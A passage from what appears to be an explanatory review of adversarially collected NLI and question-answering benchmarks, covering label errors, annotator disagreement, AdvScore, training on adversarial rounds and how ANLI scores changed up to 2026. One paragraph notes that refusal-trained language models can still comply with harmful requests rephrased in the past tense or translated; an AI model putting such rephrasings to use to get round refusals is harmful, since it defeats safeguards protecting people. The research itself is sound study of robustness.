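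Ordinary NLI datasets don't meet the standard in the second step either. Bowman and Dahl acknowledge that tasks like NLI often have no natural population of examples to sample from, and that the usual crowdsourcing methods produce many repetitive, easy cases. They think the complaints that led people to adversarial collection are justified, but they would prefer to build better conventional test sets, with broader coverage, more reliable labels and enough examples to detect small differences between models.

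A defender of adversarial collection can accept the whole argument and reply that the test sets have a different purpose. A verified failure proves that the model gets at least one such example wrong, and a group of similar failures can point to a fault worth fixing. The examples don't need to be representative for either use, but they do for estimating how often the model fails, so researchers also need an ordinary test set. Bowman and Dahl suggest a similar combination, in which researchers would use a conventional benchmark for frequent testing and hold periodic contests to compare how hard it is to write valid examples that fool different systems.

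The reply is strongest where users try to defeat the model. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) leaves out adversarial examples, meaning slightly altered inputs, because they generally don't resemble the unusual cases that occur in real use. It makes an exception for users who deliberately optimise their inputs against the model. People who want to get abuse past a hate speech filter do this, so adversarial examples are closer to real use in hate speech detection than in NLI.

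### How selection concentrates label errors

Selecting the examples a model gets wrong also selects mislabelled examples, because a right answer counts as an error when the label is wrong. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 examples have wrong labels and that a model gives the right answer 95% of the time. It gets 49 of the 980 correctly labelled examples wrong. It also answers 19 of the 20 mislabelled examples correctly, and these count as errors too. A test set made of these 68 apparent errors would have 19 wrong labels, or 28%, which is 14 times the original rate.

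If η is the share of wrong labels and a is the model's true accuracy, the share of apparent errors that are labelling mistakes is

ηa / (ηa + (1 − η)(1 − a))

With 2% wrong labels, this share rises from 8% for a model that is 80% accurate to 67% for one that is 99% accurate, so unverified adversarial collection gets worse as target models improve. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) cites an average of 3.3% wrong labels for ten commonly used datasets, more than the 2% assumed here, which would raise the 28% to 39%. The formula assumes that models don't share the annotators' mistakes. A model that has learned to make them would agree with some of the wrong labels, and those examples would stay out of the test set.

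Verification can remove many of a target model's apparent errors. In ANLI, people other than the writers failed to confirm 38% of them in round 1 and 51% in each of rounds 2 and 3. The rise fits the formula, since the later targets were better models, but writers also had more attempts and may have resorted to more doubtful hypotheses. Some of the unconfirmed examples were debatable rather than wrong.

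Verifiers make mistakes too, so some wrong labels will get through. If half of the apparent errors were really the writers' mistakes, and each verifier independently judged correctly 90% of the time, a majority of three would confirm 97% of the real model errors and 3% of the writers' mistakes. About half of all apparent errors would pass, and about 3% of those would have wrong labels. With verifiers who were right only 85% of the time, 6% would have wrong labels. Verifiers who share the writer's misconceptions would let more wrong labels through.

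These invented numbers are close to what the linguist found in ANLI. She disagreed with the label on about 2.6% of the development examples and thought that roughly another 3% could reasonably have more than one label, so perhaps 6% of the examples are doubtful. *Lost in Inference* (2024) reports that even the largest models it tested scored no higher than 70% on ANLI. Unless the linguist overlooked a great many doubtful labels, most of the shortfall of at least 30 points came from real mistakes by the models.

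### Labelling mistakes and real disagreement

A single expert may well underestimate how often people disagree. Bowman and Dahl, for example, ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of American English would say no, but some people, including regulators, have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. More careful annotation won't settle a question like this.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, count a label as an error if the annotator chose it for an invalid reason and as legitimate variation if the reason is valid. Their annotators explained each label they gave to 500 MNLI examples, then judged whether each explanation supported its label, producing 1,933 explanations and 7,732 judgements. GPT-4 was the best automatic method at telling errors from variation but did worse than people. ANLI's writers also gave a reason whenever they fooled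 the model, so someone could run a similar check on its test set.

Another approach is to ask many more people. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, built the ChaosNLI dataset by collecting 100 labels for each of 1,514 SNLI and 1,599 MNLI examples. They chose examples on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The new annotators had to pass a test first, and the researchers removed those who did badly on clear-cut examples mixed in with the rest.

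Two SNLI examples show the difference between a mistaken label and a disagreement among annotators. In the first, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the first five annotators called this an entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones called it neutral, so the original label was a poor estimate of what people think. In the second, a person glides under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. The original vote was again three to two for entailment, but the new vote split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral, and adding more annotators would not produce a correct answer.

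The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI examples and 32% of the MNLI examples. ChaosNLI covered only the most contested examples, and the changes amount to about 4% and 5% of the full development sets. The models of 2020 were about 90% accurate on the ChaosNLI examples with the most agreement and about 50% accurate on those with the least. Many of their apparent errors on SNLI and MNLI were therefore on examples that people also disagreed about. *Lost in Inference* found the same with newer models in 2024. Every hand-checked error by the largest models involved some ambiguity, although some of the examples they answered correctly were ambiguous too.

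Disputed labels can also hide a gap between people and models. Nie, Zhou and Bansal asked another 100 people to label a sample of 200 examples. On MNLI, this group's majority label matched the original label 66% of the time and RoBERTa matched it 67% of the time, so the model seemed as good as people. When both were compared with the majority label from the first 100 people, which is more reliable, the new group matched it 86% of the time and RoBERTa 64%.

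Researchers still use ChaosNLI. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses it to test whether models' probabilities match the spread of human labels, and *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses it in work on aligning language models with ambiguous labels. But ChaosNLI contains no ANLI examples, so it can't show how many of ANLI's labels would stay the same if 100 people voted on each example.

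The best available evidence on ANLI is how often its annotators agreed. *NOPE* (2021), which introduces a different NLI dataset, compiled these percentages.

| Measure | SNLI | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotators chose the same label | 58.3 | 58.2 | 41.6 |
| An individual's label matched the majority | 89.0 | 88.7 | 81.7 |
| No majority | 2.0 | 1.8 | 13.0 |

If we treat the majority as correct, a typical person is about 82% accurate on ANLI, 7 points lower than on SNLI or MNLI. This may underestimate accuracy on the test set, because the 13% of examples with no majority could not have passed verification and so must never have reached it. A fair estimate would need new people to label the final test examples, as Bartolo's team arranged for *Beat the AI*. Still, strong selection probably favours examples that people disagree on to some extent, as Phang and colleagues found for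 filtering.

### AdvScore

A good adversarial example should be hard for models and easy for people, and a low model score establishes only the first of these. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure of both, called AdvScore. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the properties of each question at the same time. Here the test-takers include both people and models. The probability that test-taker i answers question j correctly is

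p = σ(γ(j) · (β(i) − θ(j))), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here β is the test-taker's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is the question's discriminability, meaning how strongly success depends on skill. When skill equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%.

The share of correct answers alone can't distinguish a hard question from a bad one. "Who founded Tbilisi?" and "What is a capital of Georgia?" might have the same success rate. But the first favours skilled test-takers, while success on the second depends on whether they think of the country or the American state, so its discriminability would be near zero.

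AdvScore has three components:

- The margin μ is the difference between the probabilities that skilled people and skilled models answer correctly. "Skilled" means above the average for their group, and each group is represented by its mean skill.
- The disagreement δ is how much the estimated probability of a correct answer varies among the most skilled people, those at least one standard deviation above average.
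- The informativeness κ measures how well the question separates test-takers of different skill. It is defined through an integral that works out to γ when γ is positive, so κ = 1 − e^(−γ).

A question's score combines them as

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) · (1 + κ)

and a dataset's score is the average over its questions. Suppose skilled people have a skill of 1, skilled models a skill of 0, and a question a difficulty of 0.5. If γ is 2, people have a 73% chance and models a 27% chance, for a margin of 0.46. If γ is 0.2, the chances are about 52% and 48%, and the margin shrinks to 0.05.

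Sung and colleagues intend δ to penalise ambiguous questions, but the formula doesn't quite do this. If a question is so ambiguous that γ is zero, every expert has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, so δ is zero and adds no penalty. The question still scores badly, but only because its margin is zero. A clear question that separates good experts from excellent ones can also have a high δ and so lose points.

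The researchers scored four datasets using answers from people and ten models released between 2020 and 2024. TrickMe contains quiz questions written to fool a question-answering system, FM2 contains true-or-false claims from a game, and Bamboogle contains general-knowledge questions that require combining two facts. The researchers collected the fourth dataset, AdvQA, themselves. Trivia writers wrote its questions while watching several models' answers, and editors and players removed faulty questions, leaving 182.

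| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin μ | Disagreement δ | Informativeness κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

Two of the four datasets have had negative scores since 2022, meaning the models did better on them than the people did. TrickMe had the highest score with the models of 2020, but its score fell sharply over the next four years.

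The scores depend heavily on who answers the questions. AdvQA's answers came partly from teams of trivia experts, while Bamboogle's came from crowd workers, one of whom answered "No idea" when asked who directed the highest-grossing film. Bamboogle's negative margin might have been positive if experts had answered. The method also needs many people to answer every question, but ANLI has only a few labels per example, and its verifiers saw only examples that the model had apparently got wrong.

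Within AdvQA, questions involving common sense and everyday life contributed most to the score. One asks which play you get if you take four away from a group including Barnard and Smith. Both are Seven Sisters colleges, so the answer is *Three Sisters*. Another asks for the president of the country represented by the second letter of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. GPT-4 decoded the acronym correctly but answered "Russia" instead of naming the president.

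## Whether training on the rounds helps under other shifts

Adversarial examples are also used as training data, and the results help show what adversarial test scores measure. If robustness to adversarial examples and to natural shifts were one property, training that improves a model on adversarial examples should also improve it on new sources and topics. An adversarial test could then replace tests on new text. But if the same training raises scores on one kind of test and lowers them on the other, the adversarial score is a poor guide to how models with different training data will perform under natural shifts.

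Nie and colleagues found that training on each round's data improved scores on ANLI, but this doesn't show that adversarial collection caused the gains. They had no control group of people writing hypotheses without a model to fool, and extra NLI data of any kind might have helped.

### A randomised comparison of training sets

Kaushik and colleagues had such a control group. Their question-answering experiment, discussed above for its effect on test scores, was designed mainly to compare training sets. They randomly assigned 741 people to fool BERT, fool ELECTRA or write questions with no model present. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions on the same 10,000 passages. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

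The researchers built three training sets in the same way as the three test sets described earlier. One contained successful attacks on BERT, one a random sample of attempts to fool it, and one ordinary questions, with equal numbers of each for every passage. Each set had 11,330 questions, and three matching sets for ELECTRA had 14,556 each.

Kaushik's team then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set, ten times each. They tested the models on the *Beat the AI* questions and on 12 outside datasets from a 2019 competition on generalisation in question answering. The table shows exact-match scores for BERT and RoBERTa trained on the BERT sets, with five of the outside datasets as examples. The last row is a simple average of the published scores.

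| Test set | BERT, ordinary | BERT, attempts | BERT, successes | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, attempts | RoBERTa, successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions against BiDAF | 30.1 | 29.6 | 25.1 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 46.3 |
| Questions against BERT | 14.0 | 16.4 | 14.6 | 20.0 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
| Questions against RoBERTa | 9.1 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.1 | 30.3 | 23.5 | 41.3 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
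| NewsQA (news articles) | 32.0 | 29.6 | 22.7 | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| TextbookQA (school science) | 26.0 | 21.9 | 16.7 | 35.6 | 29.8 | 25.4 |
| SearchQA (quiz questions) | 10.6 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 24.9 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| DROP | 14.6 | 14.4 | 11.5 | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Average of all 12 outside sets | 33.2 | 30.2 | 23.4 | 43.9 | 42.6 | 38.0 |

Compared with training on ordinary questions, training on successful attacks raised RoBERTa's scores on the three adversarial test sets by 6 to 10 points but lowered its average on the outside datasets by about 6 points. Choosing between the two models by their adversarial scores would therefore mean picking the one that does worse on 11 of the 12 outside datasets.

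BERT lost even more from training on adversarial questions. Training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on 9 of the 12 outside datasets, by more than 10 points on 6 of those 9. BERT also gained much less on the adversarial sets, and training on successful attacks made it 5 points worse on the questions written against BiDAF. ELECTRA gained nothing on the adversarial sets from training on questions written to fool ELECTRA. So even the benefit on other adversarial questions depends on which model is trained.

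These results are from 2021, and all three models are now old. The experiment is still the cleanest comparison of the two ways of collecting training data, because random assignment rules out differences between the writers as an explanation.

### Attempts and successes

Comparing training on random attempts with training on successes alone separates the effect of writers trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that did. On the adversarial test sets, nearly all of RoBERTa's gain came from the writers trying. It did about as well when trained on random attempts as when trained on successes, and slightly better on two of the three sets. Kaushik's team conclude that the adversarial process may matter more than whether a question fools the model.

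The losses on the outside datasets came mostly from discarding the questions that failed to fool the model. Training on a random sample of all attempts to fool the model, instead of ordinary questions, lowered RoBERTa's average score by 1.3 points, and keeping only the successful attempts lowered it by another 4.6. For BERT, the two drops were about 3 and 7 points.

One reason is that successful attacks cover a narrower range of questions. Each BERT development set had 1,130 questions. Those beginning with "when" fell from 148 in the ordinary set to 103 among the random attempts and 50 among the successes, while those beginning with "who" fell from 220 to 182 to 159. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so writers asked for them less often, and those who did usually failed. The successes therefore provide few of these questions for training, although they are common elsewhere.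 Bowman and Dahl object that adversarial selection removes skills the target has already mastered from test sets, and the same objection applies to training sets.

Wrong labels may be another reason. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions in the study. The researchers discarded all of a writer's questions if at least a fifth of the checked ones were faulty, but this would have left many isolated mistakes. As in adversarial test sets, selection should concentrate these mistakes among the successes, though nobody has measured how many there are.

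DROP is the main exception among the outside datasets. RoBERTa scored 10 points higher on it after training on successful attacks and 14 points higher after training on random attempts. DROP was itself collected with an adversarial procedure, so this could be another case of adversarial data helping on adversarial tests. It also requires a lot of arithmetic, and the adversarial questions gave RoBERTa more practice at that. In samples of 100 questions, 18 of the random attempts against BERT and 11 of the successful attacks on it needed numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the ordinary questions.

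Neither explanation is sufficient. In the ELECTRA sets, adversarial and ordinary questions were about equally likely to need numerical reasoning, but training on a random sample of attempts to fool ELECTRA still raised RoBERTa's DROP score by about 7 points. RoBERTa also scored 34.7 on DROP after training on 11,300 questions from the original dataset, which was collected without an adversary, matching its score after training on successful attacks. The newly written ordinary questions may have been unusually poor preparation for DROP.

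### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Kaushik's writers worked against a model that was not retrained between rounds, as it usually would be. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked what would happen over many more rounds. Twenty full-size rounds would have been too expensive, so they reduced the task to ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects such as Michael Faraday's childhood, yellow fever and a badly made squirrel cage.

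In each round, which took about a day, crowd workers wrote 550 hypotheses under each of three conditions. Some had no model to fool, some tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and others tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round on all the data from that condition. Each worker wrote ten hypotheses about one paragraph, with each hypothesis meant to be either entailed or not entailed by it. At least three other workers then labeled each hypothesis. It stayed in the data if the first three agreed on the label or, when they disagreed, if four out of five did.

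By round 20, workers with no model were still writing hypotheses like "michael faraday's mother was named margaret", which the paragraph states almost directly. A worker facing the retrained model wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts." The paragraph entails this because it calls his father the third of ten children, but the model got it wrong.

For the test, three of the paper's authors and five other NLI researchers wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same paragraphs, without a model to fool. They removed 21 that too many crowd workers had labelled differently. People averaged 93.2% on the rest.

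Ordinary data worked best for the first four rounds, after which its advantage disappeared. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the retrained condition was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate.

Wallace and colleagues compared the final models with McNemar's test, which uses only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The retrained condition beat the ordinary one (p < 0.01) and the fixed-target one (p < 0.05), and the fixed-target condition beat the ordinary one (p < 0.05). These tests account for chance in the choice of test examples but not in the choice of writers. The researchers ran each condition only once, with 104 to 121 workers, so a few especially inventive people could have influenced the results.

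The table compares the three datasets. ALBERT, a later pretrained model that nobody had tried to fool in this experiment, had an accuracy of 69.1% before training on any of them.

| | No model | Fixed target | Retrained target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that passed verification | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Accuracy of ALBERT on the expert test | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| Different word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
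| Mean length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a hypothesis-only model | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share of the more common label | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |

The advantage carried over to ALBERT but was smaller, at 16% fewer errors than with ordinary data. The adversarial examples were also longer and more varied, which is what the researchers had hoped for. (They counted word pairs after cutting all three datasets to the same size.)

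The evidence that the rounds contain fewer shortcut cues is weaker. A hypothesis-only model scored about 6 points lower on the retrained condition's data than on ordinary data, but the labels there were also more evenly balanced. Always guessing the more common label would score about 4 points lower too, which leaves only about 2 points of the difference to explain.

The experiment's test hypotheses came from new writers but concerned the same ten paragraphs as the training data, which had about 700 examples per paragraph, so they do not test transfer to new texts. Wallace's team also tried the final models on MNLI examples from genres outside MNLI's training set and on HANS, which tests whether models mistake shared words for entailment. All three models and the starting model did about equally well. Twenty rounds of adversarial data therefore improved the model on the ten paragraphs but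 made no clear difference on MNLI or HANS.

### Why the two studies disagree

Wallace's team attribute the difference to the number of rounds. As the model improves, its old weaknesses disappear, and writers have to look for new ones. Over 20 rounds their examples could cover much of what the task requires, whereas examples from a single round would mostly target a few weaknesses of one model.

Retraining the target is probably part of the explanation, because it produced better data than keeping the target fixed. But collecting against a fixed target also produced better data than ordinary collection, and retraining can't account for that. Kaushik's training sets didn't lack examples either, since each was larger than any of Wallace's.

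Repetition may matter more. Kaushik's BERT sets averaged about three questions per passage, while Wallace's datasets had about 700 hypotheses per paragraph. People can easily write three different questions about a passage without help. Once a crowd has written several hundred hypotheses about the same paragraph, it has used the obvious ones many times, and a model that already gets them right gives writers a reason to try something else. If this is correct, adversarial collection is most useful for covering a small body of text thoroughly and would do less for a dataset that already draws on thousands of passages.

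The two teams also kept different examples. Wallace's training data included failed attacks as well as successful ones, and other people had verified every label. Wallace's adversarial conditions therefore resemble Kaushik's random attempts, which did much less harm than the successful ones. One task was labelling a hypothesis as entailed or not and the other was finding a span of text, but neither experiment shows whether this difference matters.

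The choice of test set alone could reverse the result. Kaushik's outside tests changed the source of the text and often the style of question. The experts who wrote Wallace's test kept the text and tried to make the examples difficult. They drew loosely on ANLI's classification of inference types, which describes examples that had fooled models, so the test may favour data collected in a similar way. On HANS and MNLI, where adversarial data gave no advantage, Wallace's results are much closer to Kaushik's.

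Separating these explanations would require running many rounds over thousands of passages and testing the models on new sources. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much as ordinary ones in Wallace's experiment, so a fair comparison would also give the ordinary condition about twice as many examples.

### Imitating human attacks

A cheaper way to get more adversarial data is to train a language model to imitate the human writers. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) did this with the first round of ANLI. It used T5, which is about as capable as the BERT model it aimed to improve, so that any gain would come from the data and not from a stronger model's knowledge.

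The simpler method, direct imitation, trains T5 on the human attacks to write a hypothesis from a premise and a target label. The other method, imitation plus controlled exploration, adds a small classifier that uses T5's internal activations to estimate how likely the text so far is to fit the target label. The system adjusts T5 to raise that estimate before it picks each new word. This method mostly recombines phrases from the human attacks. For example, it produced "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016" from one hypothesis about a county's growing population and another about a mountain resort.

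The table shows the accuracy of BERT in percent. It had not trained on any examples from rounds 2 and 3.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 21 | not reported | not reported | 90 | 86 |
| These and round 1 | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 | 82 | 77 |
| These and direct imitations | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 74 | 69 |
| These and imitations with controlled exploration | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 | 75 | 66 |

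The imitations raised accuracy on the unseen rounds by roughly 7 to 11 points. Existing programs that attack a model by swapping words or adding random changes did not achieve this. When Sinha and colleagues applied their methods to Vidgen's hate speech data, the improvement on later rounds was only about 0.02, close to the margin of error, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

BERT probably didn't learn much about inference from the ANLI imitations. When the researchers checked 100 examples from each method, only 39% of the direct imitations had the correct label, barely more than random labels would give, but training on the direct imitations still raised accuracy on round 3 by 11 points. BERT may have picked up the habits of ANLI's writers, many of which carry over between rounds. A RoBERTa model trained on all three rounds scored 46.3% and 42.8% on rounds 2 and 3 without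 seeing the premises, higher than any score in the table. That model had the advantage of training data from the same rounds, but its results show that a score near 40% doesn't require inference.

Sinha's team also caution that they tested against attacks collected years earlier. People who could see the new model's answers might find other ways to fool it, but the team did not run a new round to test this.

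### The cost on ordinary test sets

Adding the imitations to the training data sharply lowered accuracy on ordinary tests. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 86% to 77% after training on the human attacks, and to 66% after adding the best-performing imitations. On SNLI it fell from 90% to 82% and then to 75%. The 20-point loss on MNLI is larger than the gain on either unseen round.

Adversarial training often improves accuracy on adversarial inputs but lowers it on ordinary ones, according to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*. Dinan's detector of offensive messages, for instance, lost about five points on its original test set over three rounds.

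Much of the loss on the original test set is avoidable if the original data stay in the training mix. Sinha's team took a classifier already trained on SNLI and MNLI and trained it further on attacks. Nie's team instead trained RoBERTa on SNLI, MNLI and ANLI together, and it still scored about 91% on MNLI. In Kaushik's experiment, RoBERTa's exact match on the original test questions was 73.5 after training on the original data, 41.4 after training only on successful attacks, and 72.6 after training on both. Training only on ordinary new questions also gave a low score, 51.0, so most of the drop came from leaving out the original data rather than from using attacks.

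However, mixing did not protect the model on other datasets. The next table shows RoBERTa's average exact match over the 12 outside datasets, again calculated from the published scores.

| Training data | Average on 12 outside datasets |
|---|---|
| Original data (23,100 questions) | 46.6 |
| Original data and 11,330 ordinary questions | 47.7 |
| Original data and 11,330 random attempts | 47.0 |
| Original data and 11,330 successful attacks | 42.2 |

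Adding successful attacks to the original data made RoBERTa worse on 10 of the 12 datasets, although its score on the original test questions hardly changed. A researcher who checked only the original test set and an adversarial one would have seen a large gain at almost no cost. (The published scores for BERT and ELECTRA in this setting are nearly identical on most datasets, probably because of a copying error, so only RoBERTa's are used here.)

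Another survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is more favourable, describing adversarial training as a way to improve generalisation to new distributions. However, its examples are mostly small automatic changes to a model's inputs, such as those made by FreeLB, rather than training on adversarially collected data. Awadalla and colleagues found that FreeLB made no noticeable difference to effective robustness in question answering.

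### Tests on large language models

Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on large language models in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, on 10,000 SNLI examples, then tested the models on difficult outside datasets, including all three rounds of ANLI, and easier ones such as MNLI. They classed a dataset as difficult if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it.

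| Model | SNLI | Difficult outside sets | Easier outside sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no fine-tuning | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on SNLI | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with misclassified examples added | 92.3 | 59.4 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no fine-tuning | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned on SNLI | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |

Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini and Gemini on SNLI raised their scores on SNLI but lowered them on the difficult datasets, by 5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11 for Gemini. To limit this loss, Stacey and colleagues looked for more SNLI examples that the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini got wrong. They replaced randomly chosen examples in the training set with these, keeping the total at 10,000, and fine-tuned the model again.

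Training on the rounds did not help. Average accuracy fell slightly on both groups of datasets and was also slightly lower than with random replacements. Accuracy on some individual datasets changed more. It rose by about 7 points on a dataset about causes and effects but fell by almost 3 on ANLI's third round.

The experiment is only a partial test of adversarial collection, because nobody wrote new examples or checked the labels. The model is about 92% accurate on SNLI, so it would have misclassified only around 750 of the 10,000 further examples. If 2% of SNLI's labels are wrong, the previous section's formula for label errors implies that about a fifth of those 750 were mislabelled. The result still fits Kaushik's finding that selecting examples that a model fails on is a poor way to prepare it for other datasets.

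Other ways of choosing examples worked better. When Stacey's team prioritised complex examples, accuracy improved on the difficult datasets. Replacing some of the SNLI data with examples that a language model had written about other subjects substantially improved accuracy on the easier datasets, and making these examples more complex improved it on both groups. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) similarly reports that NLI models generalised better to new domains when trained on examples that a language model had written, balanced across subjects, lengths and labels, with no target model to fool. Variety seems to help even without an adversary, which supports the view that Wallace's adversarial data worked well because they were varied.

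Some researchers now automate the whole cycle. *VAULT* (2025) has a language model write hypotheses, keeps those that the target model mislabels but several other language models label as intended, and retrains the target on them. The paper claims that this data matches or surpasses human-written data with far fewer examples. *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that groups the failures by type and learns which types are most useful for retraining. The system's reward rises as the target's accuracy on validation data improves, and falls if the target gets worse on ordinary examples or needs more data.

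Kazoom and colleagues report that training on automated rounds improved RoBERTa-base, the smaller RoBERTa model, from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI, from 75.0% to 81.0% on ANLI and from 54.7% to 72.0% on MNLI. The starting scores are hard to reconcile with other work. In Stacey's experiments, the larger RoBERTa model scored between 28% and 43% on ANLI's three rounds and about 86% on MNLI after training on all of SNLI. Kazoom's smaller model starts far higher on ANLI and far lower on MNLI, and a difference in model size can't explain both. Until someone reproduces the baselines, the gains are weak evidence that automated rounds help under other shifts.

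Narrow coverage is also a problem when developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that current adversarial training fails to generalise partly because small, fixed datasets can't cover the variety of natural language. Models trained this way can still comply when someone rephrases a harmful request in the past tense or translates it into another language.

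## How long an adversarial benchmark stays informative

Researchers usually pick target models from the best available, and those models soon fall out of use. ANLI's targets, BERT and RoBERTa, are now far behind the systems people use, but its test sets haven't changed since 2019. How informative the test sets still are depends on how newer models score on them and why those models still make mistakes.

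### ANLI scores from 2019 to 2026

Large language models did badly on ANLI at first. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that the largest version scored 34.6% on round 1 with no examples in its prompt and 36.8% with solved examples. Random guessing scores about 33%, and the best fine-tuned model of the time had reached 73.8%. Three years later, text-davinci-003 scored 48.4% in tests by Yuan's team.

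In 2024, *Lost in Inference* tested six models on the development set of round 3: Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and two sizes of Mixtral. All six were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They did poorly without examples and much better with one, but gained little from more than three or four. The largest models far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT but stayed below 70%.

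Larger models clearly beat smaller ones in both families, so ANLI still separated strong models from weak ones. It could also track progress during training. A 70-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained from scratch began to improve on ANLI after 250 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and passed the fine-tuned BERT after 500 billion.

The newest scores come from two papers published in November 2026. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six open models, with roughly 4 to 30 billion parameters, on round 3 and reported macro-F1 over the three labels. Without examples, the three smaller models scored between 45.5 and 47.0 and the three larger ones between 60.0 and 61.5. With the best selection of examples, the ranges rose to 50–53 and 64–67. These higher figures somewhat overstate the models' performance, because each is the best result from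 many different prompts.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on all three rounds and on MNLI. They also reran the RoBERTa model that Nie's team had trained on ANLI. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned (a smaller version for MNLI) | 87.8 | 56.1 |
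| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 77.9 |

ANLI separates models that MNLI does not. The two OLMo models are level on MNLI but 10 points apart on ANLI. A loss that is small on an easier test can also be much larger on ANLI. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) replaces the text with a graph of simple statements before classifying it, which lowers scores by 1.9 points on SNLI and 9 to 14 on ANLI. Many other benchmarks no longer separate the leading models, according to a 2026 analysis by Akhtar and colleagues that *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) summarises.

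The scores in the table probably understate what several of these models can do. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis switched reasoning off wherever they could, so only Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering. Some models also favoured one label regardless of the input. Muse Glimmer, for example, gave the same answer to 56% of the round 1 examples, although the three labels are about equally common. Correcting for such preferences raises OLMo 3 32B's average from 61.6% to 64.0%. Grok's score is less certain than the others because it covers only the first 400 items of each task, and its lead over Qwen could be due to chance.

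ARC Prize, which runs puzzle benchmarks, added GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 to its results in November 2026. Nobody appears to have published ANLI scores for them, so it is unclear whether ANLI is still difficult for models of that strength.

### Obsolete targets

ANLI's verified model error rates are for the BERT and RoBERTa models of 2019. Grok 4.7's 78% on examples written to fool those older models doesn't predict how it would do on new examples written to fool it. Getting a comparable error rate for Grok would require writers who can see its answers and look for its weaknesses.

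ANLI has become fairer over time in one respect. Its examples were written to fool BERT and RoBERTa models, which puts similar models at a disadvantage, but this matters less when a comparison includes no close relatives of either. For less closely related models, ANLI is mostly a set of hard NLI examples rather than one aimed at their particular faults.

ANLI's examples are still much harder than new examples that weren't written to fool a model. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two language models write hypotheses for them. Some hypotheses imitated MNLI's style and others avoided its best-known shortcut cues. OLMo 3 7B got 98.2% of the first kind right and 94.6% of the second, compared with 51.4% on ANLI. Part of this gap comes from filtering, because the researchers kept a new example only if every volunteer who labelled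 it agreed with the intended label.

### Test items in the training data

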